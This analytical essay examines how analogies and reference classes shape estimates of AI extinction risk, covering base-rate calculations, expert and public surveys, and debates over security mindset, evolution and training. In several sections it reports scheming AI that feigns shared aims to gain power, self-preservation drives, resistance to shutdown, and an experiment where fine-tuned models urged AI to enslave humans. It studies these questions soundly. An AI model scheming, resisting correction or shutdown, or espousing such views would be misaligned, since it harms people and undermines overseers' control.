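Gentner's theory explains why someone expects a particular outcome, but not how likely they think it is. To estimate a probability, they need a reference class, which is the set of past cases they think AI belongs with, and a base rate, which is how often the outcome occurred in those cases.

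### One question, three reference classes

Suppose a forecaster wants the probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100, and uses nothing except the record of one reference class. A simple method is Laplace's rule of succession. If an outcome occurred in s out of n past cases, the probability that it occurs in the next one is:

$$P = \frac{s+1}{n+2}$$

The rule assumes that the forecaster considered every rate from 0% to 100% equally likely before looking at any cases. It never gives 0% or 100%, which is useful when a record contains only successes or only failures.

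If she sees AI as a technology, she might list 50 major ones, from fire to gene editing. None has wiped out humanity, so the rule gives 1/52, or 1.9%.

If she sees AI as a rival species, she might count the human species that were still around when ours spread across the world. Scientists have named at least four: the Neanderthals, the Denisovans and the small humans of Flores and Luzon. All four are extinct, so the rule gives 5/6, or 83%.

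If she sees AI as an engineered system, she might choose nuclear power as her analogy. Reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, and five have had major meltdowns (one each at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, and three at Fukushima). That gives a risk of about 1 in 3,300 per reactor per year. To turn this into a risk of extinction, she has to guess how many AI systems could fail in a comparable way and what share of those failures would kill everyone. With ten systems running for 74 years and one failure in 100 killing everyone, she gets 0.22%.

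| Reference class | Record | Probability of extinction | Range for the underlying rate (90%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past technologies | 0 extinctions in 50 | 1.9% | 0.1% to 5.7% |
| Other human species | 4 extinctions in 4 | 83% | 55% to 99% |
| Nuclear reactors | 5 meltdowns in 20,000 reactor-years | 0.22% | 0.10% to 0.39% |

Before she has looked at any facts about AI, the odds she gets from the analogy with other human species are 255 times the odds she gets from the analogy with past technologies. That is a bigger gap than the factor of 208 between the concerned and sceptical groups at the end of the Forecasting Research Institute's 22-person study.

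She also has to decide which cases belong in each class. If she adds the seven living species of great ape to the four extinct kinds of human, the record becomes 4 extinctions in 11 and the estimate falls to 38%. If her question is about a permanent loss of control instead of extinction, she may count the apes as losers too, since they survive mainly where humans let them, and the estimate rises to 92%. With technologies, she could count only five that seem powerful enough to threaten everyone, which gives 14%, or a thousand inventions of every kind, which gives 0.1%.

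The spread shows how much new cases should change her mind. One more harmless technology would leave her estimate based on technologies at 1.9%, but discovering one human species that had survived alongside ours would lower her estimate based on other human species from 83% to 71%.

The reactor estimate has the narrowest range, which is misleading because it covers only uncertainty about the rate of meltdowns, for which there is plenty of data. If she varies her guess for the number of systems from one to 100, and her guess for the share of failures that kill everyone from one in 1,000 to one in ten, the estimate runs from 0.002% to 20%. Engineers' good records could therefore make her overconfident about a question on which those records offer little evidence.

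The records may also be biased. If a technology had killed everyone, nobody would be left to record it, so survivors will always count zero human extinctions. With species, a forecaster may remember dramatic extinctions more easily than the many cases where a clever new species left most others alone. She could combine several reference classes, but she would still have to decide how much weight to give each.

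### The range of comparisons in use

*AI is Like…* (Institute for Law & AI, 2023), by Matthijs Maas, lists 55 analogies for AI from expert, policy and public debate. Maas groups them by whether they describe what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it, what people use it for, or what side effects it has. People who call AI a black box tend to focus on how hard it is to explain, while those who call it an alien tend to focus on deception and on how little we understand it. Policymakers who treat it as a product may turn to product-safety rules, which Maas warns can miss dangers that arise during a system's development.

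Few of these comparisons can provide a base rate for catastrophe. Someone who thinks of AI as a judge may worry about bias and due process, but can't use the history of judges to estimate the chance that AI will wipe out humanity. Some entries, such as "driver of global catastrophic or existential risk", state what a person already believes rather than compare AI to something else.

Maas thinks an analogy cannot really be wrong, only more or less suitable for some purpose. This is reasonable if the purpose is to notice neglected policy questions. But a forecaster who takes a probability from an analogy is assuming that AI resembles the past cases it is compared to in whatever caused their outcomes, and that assumption can be false.

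People can also learn from an analogy without taking a base rate from it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics often object that AI is a general-purpose technology, that private companies build it, and that it is harder to detect than a bomb. Hatz found that many uses of the comparison survive these objections because they don't depend on a close resemblance. Toby Ord, for example, concluded from Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project that a leading AI project could not count on a long head start, and so should not leave its safety work until just before it builds powerful AI. A reader who accepts this might raise their P(doom) slightly because of one step in a causal argument, not because of how often nuclear projects have ended in disaster.

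### What the public compares AI to

For *From tools to thieves* (2025), Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues asked Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like ___ because ___". They collected 11,790 usable metaphors in 12 different months between May 2023 and August 2024, from samples chosen to match the national population. They sorted most of these into 20 groups, using software to find similar answers and then merging groups by hand.

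People most often compared AI to a tool such as a calculator (10%), a brain (10%) or a search engine (9%). Another 4% compared it to a child, 2% to an animal, 1% to a god and 0.5% (57 people) to a thief. The researchers also used language models to score how human-like, warm and competent each metaphor made AI seem. Over the period, the share of human-like metaphors rose by 34% and average warmth rose by 41%. Average competence fell by 8%, although AI systems were improving.

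Participants then answered questions about how much they trusted AI and how willing they were to use it. Age, gender, ethnicity, the date and how often people used AI explained 12% of the variation in trust. Adding the 20 groups of metaphors explained another 3%, and adding the scores for warmth, competence and human-likeness explained 6% more. The figures for willingness to use AI were slightly lower. People who called AI a thief trusted it less, while those who compared it to a brain or a god trusted it more.

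The result for "god" shows how one comparison can lead to opposite conclusions. Maas lists "god-like AI" among the analogies that stress a force beyond human understanding or control, but many survey respondents who chose "god" were thinking of one who knows everything and can answer their questions. To predict how dangerous a person thinks AI is, we therefore need to know both which analogy they use and which relation they carry over from it.

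Cheng and colleagues did not ask about catastrophe, so their results don't show that metaphors predict P(doom). Their measure of metaphors also overlaps with their measure of trust. A person who describes AI as a "shoddy thief" has already expressed distrust, so we would expect them to report it again when asked about trust. Everyone answered the metaphor question first, and the researchers acknowledge that this may have affected later answers.

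### Tools and agents among experts

Field found a similar division among people who work on AI. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and about 10% replied. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a Cambridge fellowship, which also funded the survey. Participants rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

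| Statement | Academics | Industry | Safety researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 3.18 | 2.93 | 1.86 |
| Some AIs may have a welfare we should care about | 3.29 | 3.21 | 4.29 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 2.40 | 2.29 | 3.57 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 3.09 | 3.50 | 2.57 |
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 3.27 | 3.57 | 1.57 |
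| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 2.93 | 2.71 | 1.29 |
| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 3.35 | 3.36 | 3.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.29 | 1.86 | 2.14 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 3.95 | 3.71 | 4.71 |

Some of these beliefs tended to go together. People who expected AIs to be tools without goals were more likely to think that we can always turn them off and that the risks are overstated. Field calls this the "AI as controllable tool" view, and says its holders see AI as comparable to other software. People with what he calls the "AI as uncontrollable agent" view expect AIs to develop a drive for self-preservation, and they want researchers to take catastrophe seriously. He says they see future AI as more like a species.

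People who held the two views also had different hopes for AGI. Participants who wanted it built soon rated the statement about turning AIs off at 3.4 on average, while those who wanted it never to be built rated the statement at 1.8.

This supports the idea that analogies drive estimates of risk less strongly than it seems to. None of the nine statements compares AI to a species, so the labels are partly Field's interpretation. He also grouped beliefs, not people, and linked two beliefs if their correlation was at least 0.25, so many participants could hold a mixture of both views.

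The differences between the professions also don't quite fit the analogy explanation. If the main dispute were over whether AI is a tool or an agent, the groups should differ most on whether AIs will have goals and drives. Safety researchers and academics were about half a point apart on goals and a third of a point on self-preservation, but more than one and a half points apart on whether people can turn AIs off and on whether the risks are overstated. Many academics seem to accept that an AI could have drives of its own but still think people could control it.

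Field's sample appears to include only seven or eight safety researchers. The percentages for each profession are consistent with eight among the 86 people who gave their job, while the averages in the table are consistent with seven. With so few people, the half-point difference on goals could easily be due to chance, although the differences on turning AIs off and on overstated risks are probably too large for that. The sample may also be skewed, because the response rate was 10% and people already interested in AI safety may have been more willing to reply.

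### Whether ignorance explains the tool view

Field also asked how well participants knew four ideas from AI safety. Of the participants, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had heard only the name. This is the claim that agents with very different goals would pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. The figure was 58% for scalable oversight, which covers ways to supervise AI systems more capable than people.

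People more familiar with instrumental convergence were less likely to call the risks overstated (correlation −0.23). Of those who knew scalable oversight at least fairly well, 15% thought we could always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some people may be sceptical because they haven't encountered the arguments, rather than because they reject them.

That may be true of some people, but a correlation of −0.23 accounts for only about 5% of the variation in opinion, and eight people who study safety for a living could alone produce much of that correlation. Worry may also come first, since people who fear a catastrophe have more reason to read about it. 51% of participants expected advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and control, so at least some must have reached this conclusion without knowing the argument's technical term.

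Field tested the effect of new arguments by randomly assigning each participant one of four readings. Three were excerpts about the dangers of advanced technology, taken from Bill Joy's essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, a piece on alignment by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which describes rapid progress in the near future. The fourth, used as the comparison, was a *Wired* article about preventing the misuse of AI that didn't mention AGI or extinction. Participants then rated the nine statements again.

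Participants found Russell's excerpt the most convincing. They became slightly more concerned on average after the readings, but Field could not distinguish the effects from chance. He thinks their views may have changed so little because worldviews are hard to change. But only 87 people got past the readings, or about 22 for each, so he could have missed a moderate effect. He also did not use any of the readings to test what happens when someone pictures AI as a species instead of a tool.

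### Do analogies cause beliefs or express them?

People might fear AI because they compare it to a rival species, or they might choose that comparison because they already fear AI and want to explain why. Either explanation would produce the patterns in the surveys by Field and by Cheng and colleagues. To tell them apart, researchers have to randomly assign people different analogies.

The best-known experiments of this kind are about crime. In *Metaphors We Think With* (2011), Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky first asked 28 people how to deal with a literal virus or wild beast in a city. Those who imagined a virus wanted to find its source and prevent its spread, while those who imagined a beast wanted to hunt it down and kill or cage it. Other people then read a text that described rising crime in an invented city as either a beast or a virus. In one experiment, 71% of people who read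 "beast" proposed tougher enforcement, compared with 54% of those who read "virus". Hardly anyone mentioned the metaphor when asked what had influenced them.

This fits Gentner's account well, because people applied to crime what they would do about a beast. But Maas points out that most people favoured enforcement whichever word they read, so the metaphor only changed the size of the majority. It also had no effect when it came at the end of the text, after people had read the facts. A new analogy for AI may likewise have little effect on an expert who has spent years in the field.

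Other researchers have had trouble repeating the result. *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* (2014) describes four follow-up experiments, which included a version of the text with no metaphor for crime. People favoured enforcement more after reading about crime, but it made no difference whether the text called crime a beast, a virus or neither. Part of the metaphor's apparent influence in the original experiments may have come from how the researchers set up the text and the questions.

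Thibodeau and Boroditsky returned to the question in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (2015). They found that opinion about crime had shifted since their earlier work. This matters because testing the metaphors requires knowing which policies people currently associate with a beast or a virus. After accounting for the shift, they again found that the metaphor affected people's choices. A fair reading of the dispute is that a single metaphor can sometimes influence which policies people choose, but that the effect is modest and easy to miss.

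The implications for AI are unclear. Most people already have opinions about crime and some experience of it, so one word may not add much. Fewer have firm views on machines more capable than humanity, so a comparison could matter more there. But the people in the main dispute over AI risk have met dozens of competing analogies, so any single one may matter less to them.

### Experiments that changed the picture of AI

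No published experiment seems to have varied the analogy for AI and then asked people how likely a catastrophe is, though a few come close. Bingaman and colleagues called their frightening message "Pandora's box", but it was also a plain claim about the end of humanity, so their results can't separate the effect of the analogy from that of the claim.

In *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020) varied whether they described an AI agent to users as something like a toddler, a wry teenager or an experienced butler, then looked at how people experienced working with it. People rated the agent more highly after a description that suggested low competence, apparently because it then exceeded their expectations. An analogy might also affect judgements of risk through the expectations it sets. Someone who thinks of AI as autocomplete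 may be more alarmed by clever deception than someone who expected an alien mind.

The FrameWorks Institute, which studies how to communicate about social issues, tested several definitions of AI. Its *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) reports that 21% of participants said their understanding of AI had changed. The two best definitions helped people see that AI detects patterns in data and made them focus less on AI as sentient or conscious. This suggests that a short text can move people away from picturing AI as a conscious being, but it doesn't show whether they then thought AI was safer.

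*Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026) describes an experiment that measured perceived risk with a single question. The researchers tested eight designs of a decision-support system, some more human-like than others, and examined whether human-like design affected perceived risk through trust. But the experiment varied the system's design rather than telling people that AI is like a person, and it measured the perceived risk of relying on one adviser, which is very different from the risk of extinction.

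Researchers also know little about the analogies that matter most in this debate. Making Science Public's *Metaphors for AI*, an overview of recent work, found no academic study of the metaphors used in AI safety, such as "guardrails" and "alignment". It calls for research on whether experts and the public use different metaphors.

A direct test would be fairly cheap. Researchers could give everyone the same facts about AI, add a comparison with software, a rival species or a nuclear reactor for all but a control group, and ask everyone to estimate the probability of extinction. With about 390 people in each group, they would have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.2 standard deviations. If the public's estimates vary as widely as they seemed to in Coleman and colleagues' survey, a shift of that size would move someone from 5% to about 8%. They would also need to ask again some weeks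 later and find out what people took from the comparison, since those who compared AI to a god evidently didn't all mean the same thing.

For now, the best evidence on experts is the 22-person study, in which each side heard the other's comparisons for eight weeks. Few participants changed their views much, which suggests that hearing a new analogy is not enough to change a committed person's mind. But one participant who was concerned about AI risk lowered their forecast after learning more about extinctions that followed the arrival of humans, so the base rate does seem to have mattered to them.

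## Intuitions from software engineering and computer security

Two people who compare AI to software can reach opposite conclusions about its risks, because programmers learn different things about failure in different jobs. A website maintainer sees faults appear in use, fixes them, and can switch the server off if things get bad. Someone who defends a bank's network sees attackers find faults that no test had revealed, and may never recover stolen money. Only the maintainer's experience fits what Field calls the "AI as controllable tool" view.

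### Fixing faults as they appear

Companies ship most software with bugs, and this is often sensible. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants a much stricter approach to AI, accepts it for many products. His *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017) is a dialogue between a security expert and an investor in a drone company. The expert says that fixing bugs as they show up is probably the best use of limited resources if a program isn't connected to the internet, has few users, handles no money or valuable data, and can't injure anyone.

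Companies often take a similar approach even when money is at stake. A reader who had worked in fraud prevention commented on the dialogue that large firms accept some fraud losses every year as a small cost. A hundredfold increase would bankrupt them, but they think that is unlikely. Another reader replied that a firm with many small security holes should be less sure that its losses will stay small.

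Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, applies the engineering approach to AI. In *AI pause will likely backfire*, she argues that feedback loops are central to alignment, because developers learn to make AI safe by building systems, seeing what goes wrong and correcting it. She also argues that a pause in AI research would make a catastrophe more likely.

This works if faults show up early, the first failures do little damage, and people can still stop the system. An engineer who has spent twenty years in those conditions may assume, without noticing, that they also hold for AI.

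### Looking for the fault nobody imagined

In *The Security Mindset*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2008) recalls opening a children's ant farm and finding a card to fill in so the company would mail him ants. His friend was surprised that anyone could get ants by mail, but Schneier was more interested that the company would send live ants to anyone he named. He thinks security professionals habitually look for ways to make a system fail, while engineers mostly think about how to make it work.

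MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), an earlier dialogue by Yudkowsky, uses numbers to show why very rare faults can matter. A program that accepts one kilobyte of input has about $10^{2400}$ possible inputs. If $10^{100}$ of them make it misbehave, a random input has a 1 in $10^{2300}$ chance of doing so. Even with a billion random inputs a second, the program would almost certainly never fail in the lifetime of the universe, but an attacker who understands it might find a harmful input quickly.

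Yudkowsky thinks the search matters more than the attacker, because any process that selects strongly for some outcome can push a system into states its designers never considered. His *AI safety mindset* applies this to AI, which may be smarter than its designers and may find unforeseen ways to pursue whatever it is optimising for.

The dialogue also distinguishes between blocking attacks and removing the assumptions that a system's safety depends on. A programmer who worries about stolen passwords might encrypt the password file and hide the key. It is better to store only a one-way hash of each password, a scrambled version that the computer can use to check a login but can't turn back into the password. The system then stays fairly safe even if someone reads the file.

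Hiding seven keys in seven places on a disk would help less than it seems to. If a thief had an independent 10% chance of finding each key, the chance of finding all seven would be one in 10 million. But a thief who finds two has probably discovered a way to read the whole disk. If two keys always lead to the other five, the chance is closer to one in 100.

Yudkowsky reasons the same way about switching AI off. He describes a conversation with someone who doubted that an AI left unsupervised overnight could improve itself and gain power so fast. Yudkowsky replied that safety shouldn't depend on that guess. He said the system should suspend itself after a set amount of improvement until a programmer approves it, because an operator with a stop button might react too slowly.

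### A thousand points of failure

Suppose a system has 1,000 parts, and each has a 0.1% chance of containing a serious fault. If the faults are independent, the chance of at least one is:

$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 63\%$$

Every part is 99.9% reliable, but the system probably has a fault. The table shows how likely a fault is under other assumptions.

| Assumption | Chance of at least one serious fault |
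|---|---|
| 1,000 independent parts, 0.1% each | 63% |
| The same, but 0.01% each | 9.5% |
| The same, but 1% each | 99.996% |
| Ten groups of 100 parts, where a whole group fails together (0.1% per group) | 1.0% |
| Every part has an independent backup, also with a 0.1% chance of a fault | 0.1% |
| Every part has a backup, but one in ten faults affects both | 9.5% |
| Testers find and repair 90% of faults before they do harm | 9.5% |
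| Testers find and repair 99% of faults before they do harm | 1.0% |

Correlated faults make a flawless system more likely, but they also make failures larger. With ten groups of 100 parts, the expected number of faulty parts is still one, but the faults come a hundred at a time. This matters for AI because a company may run many copies of one model, all with the same flaws.

Backups help a lot if they fail for different reasons than the parts they back up. If one in ten faults affects both a part and its backup, the chance that both fail is almost 100 times as high as it would be if they failed independently. An AI that monitors another AI could share its faults if developers trained both on similar data.

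Repair reduces the risk only from faults that people can find while failures are still survivable. If testers repair 99% of faults but the rest appear only when a system is powerful enough to resist correction, the remaining 1.0% is what matters. If all the faults are of that kind, the chance is still 63%.

As with the reactor meltdowns, turning any of these percentages into a P(doom) requires a guess about how often a serious fault would lead to catastrophe.

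### Whether trained networks break like programs

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who puts the chance of doom at about 5%, thinks computer security is the wrong comparison. Yudkowsky had argued on a podcast that AI was almost certain to end humanity. In *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023), Pope replied with examples of how much rough treatment trained networks tolerate:

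- Swapping two nearby layers of a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, hardly affects its performance.
- Researchers can train copies of a network on separate tasks and add the changes together to get one that is good at several of them.
- They can join parts of separately trained networks without any retraining.
- Doubling a network's size usually works without other adjustments.

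A rocket with a fuel tank twice as big would probably explode, and a cryptographic protocol with its steps in the wrong order may protect nothing. Pope concludes that machine learning is a strange field of its own, where intuitions from older fields are unreliable.

Pope also argues that training involves no adversary. A security measure that blocks 99% of new attacks will soon block almost none, because attackers adapt. In his view, a training method that produces an AI with good values 99% of the time stays that reliable, because nothing in training adapts to defeat it. He accepts that users will attack a finished model and that a misaligned AI would itself be an adversary. But he thinks developers should aim never to create a misaligned AI, and that this task is not adversarial.

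The value of a method that works 99% of the time depends on how often people use it. If companies use it to train 100 powerful systems and the failures are independent, the chance that at least one goes wrong is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63% again. If the failures all have the same cause, the chance could be close to 1%. One bad system among 100 might not be a disaster, since the other 99 might help to contain it.

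Pope is right that learned systems are less brittle than hand-written code, but his examples mostly concern how arbitrary changes affect performance. Yudkowsky worries about changes that a search has selected. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes image classifiers that do well on ordinary pictures but fail on pictures that an attacker has found by optimisation. Networks can therefore tolerate accidents and still be vulnerable to attacks. The essay also describes attempts to fix this weakness by training networks to handle the worst inputs an attacker could find. This partly supports engineers who expect to repair faults, but they can do so only if they know to look for them.

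### Many possible failures, few actual ones

The calculation with 1,000 parts could mislead someone who counts every possible way for an AI to go wrong and treats each as equally likely. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) criticises this kind of reasoning, focusing on scheming, where an AI pretends to share people's aims while planning to gain power. Some researchers worry about scheming partly because far more goals are compatible with it than with honest good behaviour.

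Belrose and Pope reply that the same logic would rule out machine learning. They describe a network that learned four-digit addition from 992 examples, even though almost every function that fits those examples gives wrong answers to other sums. In another experiment, researchers deliberately found networks that did perfectly on their training data but no better than chance on new data. These networks were close to the one that ordinary training found, which scored 98.5% on new data. The process that selects a network matters far more than the number of bad ones nearby.

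They conclude that the probability of scheming emerging spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less. That estimate goes well beyond the evidence. Matthew Barnett, who also doubts that scheming will lead to human extinction, agreed in the comments on the essay that the counting argument is weak. But he thought it was too early to be so confident about future systems, since developers might accidentally reward scheming during training. He expects society to spend more on preventing scheming if experiments show it is a serious problem, which is the engineer's approach on a larger scale.

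Joe Carlsmith, whose report on scheming the essay criticises, replied with an example. Bob has gone to a restaurant in a city with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. If we know nothing about his tastes, we should think he probably went to a Chinese restaurant. Suppose we then learn that he recently chose golf over the cinema, although the city has ten times as many cinemas as golf courses. This shows that counting can give the wrong answer about Bob, but we still have little idea where he ate. Similarly, networks' ability to learn addition shows that training favours some solutions over others, but someone still has to show that it favours honest goals over scheming ones.

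### A small flaw that spread

In a forum discussion, Belrose said that developers can clearly steer an AI's behaviour in training, and that the question is whether this carries over to new situations. She thought the evidence from language models strongly suggested that it does.

A 2025 experiment complicated this. Jan Betley and colleagues gave language models a little extra training on computer code with security holes. None of the examples concerned politics or the future of AI, but in some answers to unrelated questions the models praised Hitler or suggested that AI should enslave humans. Quanta Magazine (2025) reports that the researcher Maarten Buyl was shocked that such a small dataset, which wasn't explicitly malicious, could have this effect. The models' original training data were many orders of magnitude larger.

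Swapping layers and training on bad code are both small changes, but only the second uses optimisation to push the network in a particular direction. The second result fits the security expert's view that directed pressure can uncover behaviour that random damage doesn't. It also undermines the idea that a small error in training will have only small effects.

The result doesn't fit the picture of brittle code either. A bug in one function of an ordinary program doesn't usually make the rest of the program behave in consistently harmful ways. The models seem to have learned something general from the examples, and the effects of good training might spread just as widely. Betley and colleagues found that the effect mostly disappeared when users in the examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a security class. Researchers at OpenAI later reported that training on a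 few hundred harmless examples largely reversed it.

Bad datasets also differ in their effects. In the follow-up experiments described in *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, a smaller open model gave misaligned answers after training on the insecure code, but not after training on "evil numbers", a set of number sequences with sinister associations. So researchers can find such problems and sometimes repair them, but they can't yet reliably predict which training data will cause them.

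Learned systems differ most from the software engineers are used to fixing in how hard their behaviour is to explain. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, points out in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* that if the Linux kernel reliably does something odd, its developers can usually explain why, often in minutes, whereas explaining why a language model answered "apple" instead of "banana" might take decades. AI developers can train the behaviour away without understanding it, but this may remove only the symptom. *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* similarly argues that having access to all of a network's numbers is very different from understanding them.

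Byrnes also warns that the optimists' evidence comes from language models. A future AI that keeps learning while it works, as people do, could change between a safety test and its next task, so passing the test would be weaker evidence of how it will behave. The optimists' case may extend beyond language models, since it depends mainly on developers being able to adjust a system's internals directly, but nobody has shown that it holds for future systems.

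### Why the estimates end up near 0 or 1

Byrnes quotes an essay in which Belrose and Pope put the risk of human extinction from AI at 1%, while Yudkowsky thinks catastrophe is nearly certain. Thinking about systems with many parts tends to push people towards such extremes. In a system of 1,000 independent parts, for example, raising the chance of a fault in each part from 0.01% to 1% raises the chance of at least one fault from under 10% to almost 100%. Few people could tell from experience which of those rates applies to a new kind of system.

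Extreme estimates can also make new evidence seem unimportant. In *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, the expert puts the odds against the drone company building a secure system at 1,000,000 to 1. Good advice might shorten those odds to 200,000 to 1, but the chance of success would still round to 0.0%. Someone who starts sure of failure can therefore accept a lot of good news and still report nearly the same P(doom).

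One way to correct for this is to allow for a chance that the whole comparison is wrong. Suppose an engineer would put the risk at 1% and a security expert at 99%, but each accepts a 10% chance that their picture of AI is mistaken, in which case they would put the risk at 30%. Their estimates become 3.9% and 92%. If a surprising result raises the chance of being mistaken from 10% to 30%, the estimates become 9.7% and 78%. The insecure-code experiment could reasonably count as such a result, because it fits neither picture well.

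Security experts already treat surprises as proof that they were wrong about how a system works. MIRI's dialogue gives the example of OpenBSD, an operating system built for security, whose developers treat any bug that could crash it as a critical security hole, even if the crash would be harmless. By the same standard, an engineer should become less confident that they understand a model when it passes every test and then misbehaves, even if the fix is easy.

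Pessimists should also be willing to change their minds. On the podcast, Yudkowsky compared AI to a first rocket, saying that a mistake is unlikely to make the rocket fly twice as high on half the fuel. Pope replied that this is true for the engineer who says the rocket will work, but that Yudkowsky is more like a critic with a list of reasons why it must fail. If some of those reasons are wrong, the rocket's chances of working should go up.

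Pope's example is Yudkowsky's assumption that generative adversarial networks, a method for training AI to produce images, couldn't have worked on the first try. Their inventor, Ian Goodfellow, said they took less than a day. One wrong guess is weak evidence about the difficulty of alignment, but a pessimist who kept overestimating how hard it is to make machine learning methods work would have good reason to lower their estimate of alignment's difficulty. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that Yudkowsky and Soares's book relies on parables and analogies where readers would expect evidence. Predictions about which safety methods will survive a determined attack would help answer that complaint, and researchers could check them within months.

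## Intuitions from biology and evolution

Programmers write ordinary software line by line, but AI developers mostly set up a training process and then find out what it has produced. That makes biology a tempting comparison, because natural selection and animal breeding also shape complicated creatures without anyone designing each part. The Institute for Law & AI's list of analogies includes AI as an organism, an animal, an evolutionary process and humanity's successor. These comparisons suggest very different probabilities of catastrophe.

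### Newcomers and the species they meet

Australia and the Americas lost most of their largest animals after people arrived, although scientists still debate how much a changing climate contributed. Someone who pictures AI as a more capable species may reason from that record. But Africa lost far fewer of its large animals, and a common explanation is that those animals evolved alongside humans and had time to become wary of them. If so, the speed of a newcomer's arrival matters as well as its abilities. A person who expects AI to improve gradually while institutions adapt could accept the comparison and still be fairly hopeful.

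Ecologists have a rule of thumb that about one in ten of the species people release into the wild establishes itself, and about one in ten of those becomes a pest. That means about 1% of released species become pests, though later studies found much higher rates among vertebrates. A forecaster who uses released species as her reference class will therefore start with a probability far below the 83% that Laplace's rule gave for other human species. Neither class fits AI well. Most released species are no more capable than the local ones, and nobody keeps redesigning them until they thrive, as companies do with AI.

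The displacement analogy also depends on the newcomer having some reason to harm the residents. Animals displace others mainly by eating them, taking their food and land, or bringing diseases. AI data centres use land and electricity, but whether powerful AIs would take more than people can spare depends on what the AIs aim for. The analogy doesn't explain where those aims come from, so the argument needs a separate account of them.

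### Breeding for tameness

Domestication suggests that people can choose which aims selection produces. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding farmed foxes in Siberia and let only the tamest reproduce. By the tenth generation, 18% of the pups eagerly sought human contact, whimpering for attention and licking people. By the twentieth, 35% did. The breeders selected foxes by their behaviour without needing to know which genes were involved, much as AI developers reward behaviour they like without understanding the network behind it.

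However, a fox can't work out that someone is testing it and act tame until it has bred, whereas a capable AI might. A breeder who makes a mistake can still overpower the fox. And breeding reliably improves only the trait people select for. For example, dog breeders who wanted flat faces also got dogs that struggle to breathe.

The familiar domestic animals also come only from successful attempts at domestication. The geographer Jared Diamond counted 148 species of large, plant-eating wild mammals that people might have domesticated, and only 14 that they did before the twentieth century. Temperament was just one of the obstacles, and people may never have seriously tried with some species. Still, an assessment of whether selection produces docile animals should include failures such as zebras as well as successes such as horses and cows.

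### What life has survived

Life has lasted more than three billion years and survived at least five mass extinctions. Individual organisms also tolerate a lot of damage. For example, yeast cells can still grow in the laboratory after geneticists delete any one of about four fifths of their genes. Someone who has spent a career studying systems like these may expect humanity to withstand the shock of AI too.

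Our species has existed for roughly 300,000 years, or 3,000 centuries. Laplace's rule gives a 1 in 3,002 (0.03%) chance of extinction in the next century. This record is good evidence that asteroids and volcanoes rarely threaten humanity, but none of those centuries had advanced AI. Life as a whole is much tougher than any one species, since more than 99% of the species that ever lived have died out.

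But deleting genes one at a time is arbitrary damage, like swapping the layers of a neural network, so it is a poor guide to how a system copes with an intelligent opponent. The moa, giant birds of New Zealand, survived repeated ice ages but disappeared within about two centuries of people arriving.

### Why contraception worries Yudkowsky and Soares

Yudkowsky and Soares have long used human evolution to argue that developers will not get the aims they train for. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

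1. Natural selection favours whatever spreads an animal's genes, including the copies that its relatives carry.
2. Over hundreds of millions of years, selection on that one criterion produced humans, who can plan and invent.
3. Humans mostly don't aim to spread their genes. They want sex, sweet food, status and the happiness of their children, all of which used to go along with reproduction.
4. Once people became capable enough to change their surroundings, these desires came apart from reproduction. People now use contraception and drink sodas with no sugar in them.
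5. AI training also selects for results. It may therefore produce systems whose aims fit the training but lead somewhere else once the systems have more power.

In a 2022 list of reasons for pessimism, Yudkowsky stressed that natural selection had a simple, exact criterion and still didn't produce minds that pursue it. If he is right, good behaviour from today's models is weak reassurance. A visitor watching humans 50,000 years ago might likewise have wrongly concluded that they were devoted to having babies.

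Soares added a claim about timing, which he called the "sharp left turn". Human abilities grew slowly for a long time and then rose quickly in many fields at once, over a period far too short for natural selection to correct what people wanted. He expects AI systems to make a similar jump, after which the methods that kept them safe will stop working.

### Pope's reply

Quintin Pope rejects the comparison of AI with evolution, as well as the one with computer security. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) argues that AI training resembles how a brain learns within one lifetime much more than it resembles natural selection.

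Pope notes that animals learn throughout their lives, but nearly everything they learned disappears when they die, leaving only a slight change in the species' genes. If a brain makes two updates a second for a 20-year generation, it makes about 1.2 billion updates for every one that natural selection makes. Humans reduce this loss by passing knowledge on through culture. Pope estimates that even if only one part in 10,000 of what people learn survives them, culture advances about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution.

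On this account, human abilities rose sharply because culture preserved a huge amount of learning that had previously been lost with each generation. AI developers have no comparable gain available, because they already put most of their computing power into training one large model directly, instead of running millions of short-lived learners and deleting each one. Pope cites a research method in which the inner learning process used 10 to 40 times as much computing as the outer one, far less than a billion times. Other researchers later got about the same results after removing almost all of the inner process.

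Pope applies the same reasoning to contraception. A person's brain learns throughout life, so someone who grows up in a city is the product of a new training run in a new environment, not a system that evolution trained on the savannah and then deployed in a city. A difference between modern and ancestral people, such as the use of contraception, therefore doesn't show that a single trained system will change its behaviour when its surroundings change.

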